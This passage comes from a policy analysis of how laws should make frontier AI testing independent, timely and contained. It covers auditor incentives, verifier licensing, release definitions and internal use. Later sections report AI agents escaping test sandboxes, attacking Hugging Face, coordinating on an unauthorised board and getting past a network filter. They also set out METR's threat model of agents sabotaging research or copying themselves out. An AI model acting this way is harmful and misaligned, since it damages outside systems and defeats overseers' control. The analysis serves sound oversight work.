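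The FRONTIER Act handles licensed assessments better in this respect. The verifier would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. Officials could also demand the unredacted text. However, the developer would still choose the verifier.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

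Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a different system for two years. Under the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund.
- Independent technical staff revisited a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports were accurate.

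The other 240 plants kept the old system. Their auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that about 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the plants under the old system.

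Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new one. This suggests that the results under the old system came from its incentives rather than a lack of skill.

The trial introduced random assignment, central funding and repeat visits together, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the improvement. A law that copied only one of them might achieve much less. Test results are also harder to check for frontier AI than for air pollution. A second inspector can measure the same chimney and get a nearly accurate reading, but a second tester of an AI model may repeat the first one's mistake. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and an established audit trade, whereas frontier AI has a few developers and a small pool of evaluators who often know each other.

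These differences weaken the case for expecting an 80% improvement, but they do not make it safer to let AI developers choose and pay their own testers. A small market may make this more dangerous, because losing one client does a tester more harm.

### Licensed verifiers and their clients

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think licensing testers would deal with fast-changing test methods. In *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, King prefers licensing to writing detailed technical standards into law, because a licensed organisation can update its methods without a change in the law. Fathom, an advocacy group that also backed California's SB 813, wants competing verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Under the bill, licence applicants would submit their proposed methods and a plan for keeping them current, and the Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the holder's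 methods became obsolete.

Competition among verifiers could improve testing if developers wanted the most thorough verifier, but weaken it if they want a quick and friendly one. To counter this risk, the bill would take away a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer ignored.

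The threat of losing its licence may be too remote to deter a verifier from leniency. Suppose a verifier has four clients that each pay $5 million a year, and a lenient report carries a 2% chance that officials notice and revoke the licence. The expected loss is 2% of $20 million, or $400,000 in annual income. A strict report costs the verifier more than that if it raises the chance of losing the client by more than 8 percentage points. These figures are invented, but catastrophes are so rare that a verifier could easily be lenient for years without anyone finding out.

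If officials repeated enough of a verifier's tests to raise the chance of discovering leniency above 25%, leniency would no longer be profitable, even if strictness always lost the client. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce a verifier's findings, but does not require them regularly. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except where a victim proves wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Few verifiers might enter the market without that protection, but it removes another reason for them to be careful.

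LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors for the bill. As of September, it showed no action since the bill went to two House committees on 23 July. This bill too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

### California's auditors without an audit

Governor Newsom signed two California laws on auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to draw up criteria for designating independent verification organisations. The agency must consider expertise, conflicts of interest and freedom from the assessed company's control. A verifier may charge market rates but may not let the fee depend on its findings.

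SB 813 expressly does not require an audit as a condition of developing or operating an AI system, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the bill's framework voluntary. A developer may still want an audit, because it would be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sued over harm from the model.

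According to the digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the companion law creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law covers. An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Earlier versions also banned auditors from joining the company for 12 months afterwards, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest mentions no such periods, only a general ban on interests or relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair independence.

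The change replaced a rule with an open-ended standard. Reasonable people can disagree about whether a job offer two weeks after a favourable audit shows that the auditor was biased. The change may have been practical, because a long ban would exclude many experts in a field where most have worked for the few large developers.

When legislators first considered AB 1405, the Business Software Alliance warned that audits were costly and that the auditing industry was still developing (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, *AB 1405*). The state agency estimated that running the 2025 version of the supervision programme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025).

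California has arranged for auditors to be vetted but doesn't require frontier developers to use them, while Illinois requires audits but has no system for licensing auditors. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", and from 2028 a developer could plausibly cite a Californian designation as evidence of it.

### Government testers

According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer argued on 17 November that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government review. His proposed American AI Security Act would require that review.

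His argument about clearances is strong. A tester can't judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapon design is correct without knowing the correct answer, which is classified. Intelligence agencies also know things about foreign hackers' methods that a private evaluator would have to guess. But a government can clear private staff, as it does with defence contractors, so the lack of clearances justifies keeping some tests inside government but not excluding private evaluators from the rest.

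The claim about capacity is weaker, because government has little to spare either. When CAISI, the American testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations. If the count began when Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, the centre averaged about two evaluations a month. One evaluation may not cover every danger, so a compulsory programme that tested 30 frontier releases a year for three dangers each might need 90 evaluations a year, roughly four times that pace.

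Under these agreements, developers frequently give the centre versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and officials can test in classified settings. Private evaluators often lack these advantages. But the agreements are voluntary. The UK's AISI also relies largely on developers' cooperation for access to unreleased models, although it has still published findings that are awkward for developers, such as those on OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5.

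A government institute can depend on politicians even though it has no product to sell. The Washington Examiner noted that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had created CAISI and that Congress had not yet written it into law. The 2024 agreements were renegotiated to reflect his directives. A secretary who creates a testing body can also redirect it, and in June 2026 the administration showed that it could force Anthropic's newest models off the market without published criteria.

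The FRONTIER Act would not remove this problem. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses verifiers. The secretary could also suspend a model in an emergency without the Under Secretary's agreement, although the final order would need written reasons. If the department had published methods relevant to the danger, it would first have to prepare a technical assessment using them.

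Private and public testers can check each other. A minister who wanted to block a disfavoured company's model would have to justify doing so despite a private evaluator's clean report, and a private evaluator that was too lenient with a client would risk being contradicted by the government's own tests. This works only if both test the same model and both reports reach someone who can publish them.

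### Promises made in September

Some developers have offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match this, ANI reported. An embedded evaluator can follow a model through training and see which results worry staff, which an outsider with a few weeks of access cannot do. But an evaluator who shares an office with the developers for a year may start to think like them, and the company can end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes uncomfortable.

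On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to AP and Forbes, but nobody can enforce it in court. Unless it agrees otherwise, a company can choose and pay its own auditor and control what the auditor sees and publishes. The pledges make it harder for these developers to argue that outside scrutiny is impossible, and a legislature could turn them into legal duties that also bind companies that didn't sign.

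### Fixing independence by rule

Lawmakers can fix the choice of tester, the payment and the route of the report now, because none of these depends on the state of test science:

*The agency shall assign an evaluator by lot from those on its public list who have no financial interest in the developer and have not worked for it in the past 12 months. The developer shall pay a fixed fee into a fund, from which the agency shall pay the evaluator. The evaluator shall send its report to the agency and the developer on the same day, and shall publish it within 60 days with only the redactions that the agency approves.*

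An official could check each step using a register, a bank statement and two dates. The agency would still need judgement to decide who belongs on the list and which redactions to allow. It would make the listing decisions before it knew which model an evaluator would test, which limits the room for favouritism. Publishing reasons for every refusal would limit it further.

Access is harder to define in advance, because the useful forms of it change. A list written in 2023 might have left out the model's written reasoning, which is now an important clue to whether it recognises a test. A drafter can avoid the list by tying the evaluator's access to that of the company's own staff:

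*The developer shall give the evaluator the same model versions, tools, computing budget and past results that any of its own employees used to test the model.*

This clause is definite and should stay current without amendment. However, every additional person with deep access could leak or steal the model, so the evaluator might have to work on the developer's premises. The clause also gives the evaluator little if the developer's own testing was poor, so the law needs to set a minimum level of access, such as access to the version with the fewest safeguards.

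A rule can also require repeat testing. The agency could have a second evaluator redo a randomly chosen fifth of the tests, which would cost little for an automated cyber range and much more for expert red-teaming. A rule cannot specify competence in the same way. A doctorate or three years' experience is easy to verify, but some people with both will miss problems that a gifted newcomer would find.

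The assignment clause also fails if the list is empty or every tester on it is busy. In that case, the Code lets the developer go ahead and allow for the uncertainty. A legislature could instead send the model to the government institute, but it would have to fund enough staff to prevent a queue and decide what happens to the release while the model is waiting to be tested.

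## When the test must take place

Lawmakers have to specify when the test must take place, and most proposals require it "before release". This deadline is unclear because a developer's staff often use a model first, selected partners may get it next, and the developer keeps changing it throughout. They also have to decide which of these steps counts as release, and whether to require a test before some of the earlier steps too.

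### Definitions of release

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) treats a model as deployed once a third party can use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. Giving a third party the model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count. The New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act has the same definition. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws also require identical transparency reports, so a developer can probably publish one report for both states.

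The EU AI Act uses "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this includes downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. It also includes internal use if the developer relies on the model for processes essential to a product or service it provides to others, or if the use affects people's rights in the EU. The guidelines are the Commission's own interpretation, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative one.

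The American definition is weak when developers give partners early access. Suppose a developer gives 40 banks a new model a month before the public gets it, so that they can find flaws in their own software. The banks are third parties using the model, so the developer's report is due on the day they get access. But if the developer asks each bank for feedback and calls the programme an evaluation, it can argue that evaluation was the main purpose and claim the exception for evaluation. A drafter could prevent this by limiting the exception to organisations that do not use the model's output in their own business.

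President Trump's June 2026 order handles release to partners better. In the text the White House published, the voluntary framework gives the government access for up to 30 days before a developer releases a covered model to "other trusted partners". That is earlier than The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* suggests when it describes a review before public release. If partners get a model in July and the public in September, the government's access would begin in June. The earlier date makes sense because a model can already leak or be misused once 40 companies have it.

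Publishing a model's parameters is the easiest kind of release to define, since it happens at a known moment. Because nobody can reverse it, a legislature could also require a delay. Samwald and colleagues list withholding the parameters at first as one possible safeguard in the Code of Practice. As a rule, it might read:

*No developer shall publish a frontier model's parameters until it has offered the model on its own servers for 60 days.*

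Users would have two months to find dangers that the testers missed, while the developer could still withdraw the model. They would not find out what the model can do once someone has removed its safeguards. A university laboratory might also be unable to pay for the servers.

The European rules leave a gap after a model is published. A company that modifies someone else's model has a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, a company could retrain it with 9 × 10^24 without having to test it again. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports cases in which fine-tuning rapidly changed an open-weight model's capabilities with far less than a third of the computation. The original developer's test is often the only one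 the law requires, so it should include some fine-tuning.

### Models in use before release

A test before release also comes too late to prevent harm that occurs while only the developer has the model. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this its main objection to safety policies built around release. Testing a car before sale works because most of the risk falls on its users. A powerful AI model can harm outsiders while it is still inside the company, much as a dangerous pathogen can escape from a laboratory.

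METR describes three ways a model could lead to harm before its public release. Someone could steal the model's parameters, employees could secretly misuse it, or AI agents could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying themselves to outside computers. METR wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use. It thinks testing before public release is still likely to be necessary, but not sufficient.

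Earlier tests would help with these dangers to different degrees. A developer can use a test to judge how well it needs to guard the parameters, though the test itself does not prevent theft. Monitoring probably does more than testing to prevent misuse by employees. METR thinks agents could begin misbehaving during training, so even a test before internal use may come too late. METR therefore recommends better security, monitoring and disclosure as well as earlier tests.

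METR's wording covers only "widespread" internal use. Developers could object that a ban on all internal use before testing would be circular, because staff have to use a model to find out what it can do, but this objection has less force against a limit on large-scale use. Internal use can also last a long time. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. It also cites Anthropic's account of using several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 internally during the later stages of training, with more and more staff taking them up.

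California and New York regulate internal use through large developers' own frameworks. Each framework must cover how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also cover how the developer reviews its risk assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively" or requires a public report when internal use begins.

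Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the developer may specify another reasonable schedule, while in New York the office that oversees the law must agree to it. A developer could use a model internally for two months and release it before the next summary was due. From January 2027, large developers may not develop, deploy or run a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. They must therefore file information about themselves before they build a model, but they do not have to test it.

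In the EU, a developer's duties can begin during training if it intends to put the model on the market. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will meet the computing threshold. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* quotes the Commission's view that a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run".

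The law is much less clear about a model that a company never offers to anyone else. Pistillo calls this an open question and sets out arguments on both sides. The Act covers providers that put AI systems "into service", which may include use inside the company. But it excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, as well as research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service. A company that also uses a model to draft contracts can hardly claim that the model is solely for research. The exclusion more plausibly covers a model used only to help design its successor, although METR would worry more about that use.

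Signatories of the Code have promised more. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include the developer's own use, and a signatory may continue that use only if it has judged the risk acceptable. But this promise would have little legal force if a court held that the Act does not cover purely internal models.

A legislature could settle the matter with numbers that officials can check in access logs:

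*The developer shall test a frontier model before more than 50 of its staff have access to it, or before automated agents have used it for more than 1,000 hours in total, whichever comes first. Use for the purpose of the test does not count.*

The second limit is necessary because one employee can start hundreds of agents. Both numbers are illustrative, and an agency could adjust them.

Another option is to require tests on fixed dates. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes plans for periodic assessments of the loss-of-control risk from each company as a whole rather than from a single model. A rule requiring quarterly tests of the most capable models that a developer's staff use would not need to define release. But a developer could still finish and publish a model between two test dates, so scheduled tests can supplement a release deadline but not replace it.

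### The Code's timetable

The Code combines several of these triggers. During development, a signatory runs lighter checks, such as automated tests, that need not meet the Code's full requirements for rigour. The signatory chooses the trigger points for these checks and justifies them in its framework. They might depend on elapsed time, training computation, the stage of development, or who has access. A worrying result can lead to a broader check or a full assessment.

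The signatory must complete a full assessment before it places the model on the market, including rigorous tests and a decision on whether the risks are acceptable. It need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. After release, it monitors the model. For its most capable models, it also sends the AI Office an updated report at least every six months, except for models that have not changed or that it will replace with a more capable one within a month.

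Officials can easily check whether a company did the full assessment before release, but not whether its earlier trigger points were sensible. The Code asks only for "appropriate" trigger points, so companies can claim to follow it whether they schedule one light check at the end of training or one every two weeks.

The developer normally gives the AI Office its report by the day of release, but the report may come up to 15 business days later if the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. An interim report must explain why the risk is acceptable, but does not have to include the detailed test results. Officials could therefore receive those results three weeks after the model's release. That delay is tolerable if the model stays on the developer's servers, but hard to defend if people can download it.

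### New checkpoints and added tools

A developer may improve a model after testing it. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, and the later checkpoint did better on both of AISI's cyber ranges. Under the Commission's guidelines, further development by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) also explains, so a new checkpoint does not automatically restart the process.

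The Code instead requires a new full assessment when there are reasonable grounds to believe that a change has materially undermined the developer's earlier justification for release. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before offering the changed model on the market. For other changes, such as new software that another company builds around the model, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to finish.

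The state laws are harder to apply when a developer adds tools to a model. Suppose a developer tests a text-only chatbot, then gives it a web browser and a command line. The parameters are the same, but the model can now carry out an attack it could previously only describe. Samwald and colleagues give additional tools as an example of a change that may require an update. California and New York require a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a model, but a developer could argue that it has modified only the product around the model.

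| Event | California and New York | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Staff start using the model | Periodic summaries of any internal-risk assessments | Lighter checks at trigger points the developer chose |
| Selected partners get access | Report due, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation | Full assessment first, if this places the model on the EU market |
| Developer publishes the parameters | Report due | Full assessment first |
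| Developer releases a new checkpoint | Report due if "substantially modified" | Full assessment first, if the change undermines the earlier justification |
| Developer adds tools | Report due if this counts as modifying the model | As for a new checkpoint |

A law could make both changes easy to detect:

*The developer shall record a digital fingerprint of the parameters, and a list of the tools, for each version it tests and each version it releases.*

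A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. An official could compare the fingerprints of the tested model and the release version to check that they are the same. If they differ, the rules could require the developer to repeat the automated tests, which costs little once they exist. A mismatch should not automatically block the release, because the developer may only have fixed a minor fault.

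### "Similarly safe or safer" models

Repeating every assessment for every model would waste evaluators' time. The Code therefore reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result, or have reached the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

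A new model qualifies for a given risk if it meets three conditions. The developer must foresee no materially different way in which the model could cause harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. It must also have no known differences, such as in its design or safeguards, that would materially increase the risk. A qualifying model needs no external evaluation for that risk before release, and the developer may also be excused from routine six-month updates and published summaries.

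*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, gives the example of a company training three models at the same time: Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models. If the company shows that Opus is safe and protects the other two in similar ways, it has very little more to do for them. This seems sensible, since an extra month of expert testing would probably reveal less on the smallest model than on the largest.

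The exemption works less well for a series of slightly better models, because the Code lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. If each of five successive models scored two points higher than its predecessor, the last would be eight points above the first. A statute should state plainly that only a model with its own full assessment can serve as a reference, and it should give that assessment an expiry date. If a reference model loses its status under the Code, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped, and the newer model may be in use throughout.

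### How long the review should last

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and test methods, including time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. That is four weeks, close to the 30 days in the June order, but the order's figure is the maximum time the government gets rather than the minimum evaluators usually need.

An earlier draft of the order, which Trump declined to sign on 21 May, had a window of up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group. Sources disagree on whether the 90 days were mandatory. The Next Web reports that they were, and that the signed order replaced them with a voluntary window. BGR describes the window as voluntary in both versions. BGR seems more likely to be right, because it compared the two texts and found only two notable differences, the length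 of the window and the role of the commerce secretary. It would probably have noted a change from compulsory to voluntary review, which would have been far more important than either. However, BGR lobbies for clients, and its summary is weaker evidence than the draft itself.

Fourteen days, or ten business days, could be enough to rerun tests that already work, but it leaves little time to notice that the test harness is erasing the model's memory, fix it and start again. Ninety days would allow more expert red-teaming, but not a laboratory trial with human participants, which takes about half a year.

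The cost of a longer testing window depends on how much it delays the release. Suppose, using invented figures, that each week of delay costs a developer $20 million. Extending the window from 14 to 30 days would then cost about $46 million if it delayed the release by the full 16 days. Suppose also that one model in ten is dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model has an expected cost of $1 billion, and that the extra time raises the share of dangerous models caught from 60% to 75%. The expected benefit is $15 million per model, so the extension isn't worth it. But if three-quarters of the extra time overlaps with work the developer has to do anyway, such as preparing safeguards, the cost falls to about $11 million and the extension is worthwhile. The start of the window matters because it affects how much of the time overlaps with that work.

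Starting early has its own cost, because the model is still changing. If a developer produces a new checkpoint every two weeks, evaluators who work for 30 days on one version will finish when it is two versions out of date. Forcing the developer to freeze the model would solve this, but would also stop it from fixing problems that the evaluators find in the first week. A law could split the work:

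*The developer shall give the evaluator a near-final version at least 30 days before release. It shall repeat all automated tests on the version it intends to release. If the average score on any test rises by more than five percentage points, it shall allow the evaluator ten more business days.*

The evaluator would do the slow work on the near-final version and use the repeat tests to check whether the conclusions still apply. Five points is an arbitrary limit, and on a test with few attempts, chance alone could push a result past it. The agency would have to set the limit for each test according to the number of attempts.

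### When a test reaches the outside world

Some tests have themselves been dangerous. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. METR later found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation scored them.

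The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on the 16th, but OpenAI did not identify its own agents as the likely attackers until the 20th. Anthropic's three break-ins, which it disclosed at the end of July, happened during misconfigured evaluations that went back to April. One of the models involved was internal. Reuters reported a fourth Anthropic case in September.

These incidents support METR's claim that a model can do harm before its release. But in these cases the testing caused the harm, so an earlier test is safer for the public only if the developer can contain it.

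Both companies then interrupted some of their work. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post of 31 August. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August. In September it announced a broader pause for its most capable models, covering both training and evaluation with tools. OpenAI's report linked this pause to an agent that had got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, while AP linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer.

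A duty to test has to allow for periods when testing is unsafe. The law should let the developer or the agency suspend a test, and should extend the release deadline by the length of the suspension. Otherwise, if the law permits release when a government review is late, a developer could release a model whose review was delayed because it was too dangerous to test.

### A duty to contain the test

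Existing laws deal with containment mostly after it fails. The Code requires an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of the developer learning that its model was involved, barring exceptional circumstances. New York allows 72 hours for a "critical safety incident" and California 15 days, but both define such incidents narrowly. Most parts of the definition require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test without hurting anyone, the incident could easily fall outside the definition.

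Criminal law is also poorly suited to these cases. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but federal computer-crime law mostly punishes intentional or knowing conduct, and these developers did not intend the break-ins.

Two members of Congress responded to the Hugging Face attack with the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Asianet Newsable, it would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Ignoring an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A kill switch would limit the damage from an escaped model, but only once someone had noticed the escape and knew whose model it was. In July, OpenAI did not work this out until a week after the attack had ended.

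The Code comes closer to prevention. It tells signatories to use sandboxes, isolated environments in which a model runs, to reduce the risk that the model copies itself outside the company. This clause protects the developer's property and protects the public from an escaped model, but it does not expressly require the developer to stop a model under test from attacking someone else's network.

A legislature could add that requirement:

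*During a dangerous-capability test, the model shall not communicate with any system outside the test environment except those the developer has listed in advance. The developer shall record all network traffic, and shall stop the test within one hour of any other communication.*

The containment clause is easier to fix as a rule than the quality of a test, because an outsider can compare the traffic record with the list without deciding what was reasonable. The clause does not name a type of sandbox, so it should last as containment methods change. It also regulates the harmful event itself rather than a proxy for it. A bare duty to test is about as definite, but a developer can meet that duty with a useless test, while it breaches the containment clause if the model gets out of the sandbox.

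Prescribing the method of containment would be much harder. A rule to cut every outside connection would be clear and would suit many hacking tests. But some tests need the internet, and a sealed environment may make it easier for the model to detect that it is being tested. A list of approved technical barriers could also become outdated as soon as a model managed to get through one of them.

A serious drawback of a strict rule on escapes is that the surest way to avoid a breach is to test with few tools and a small computing budget, which makes the test more likely to miss a danger. The penalties should therefore not discourage thorough testing. A developer that stops an escape within the hour and reports it the same day could pay little or nothing beyond the cost of the damage. One that fails to keep the traffic record should pay a large fine even if no model escaped.
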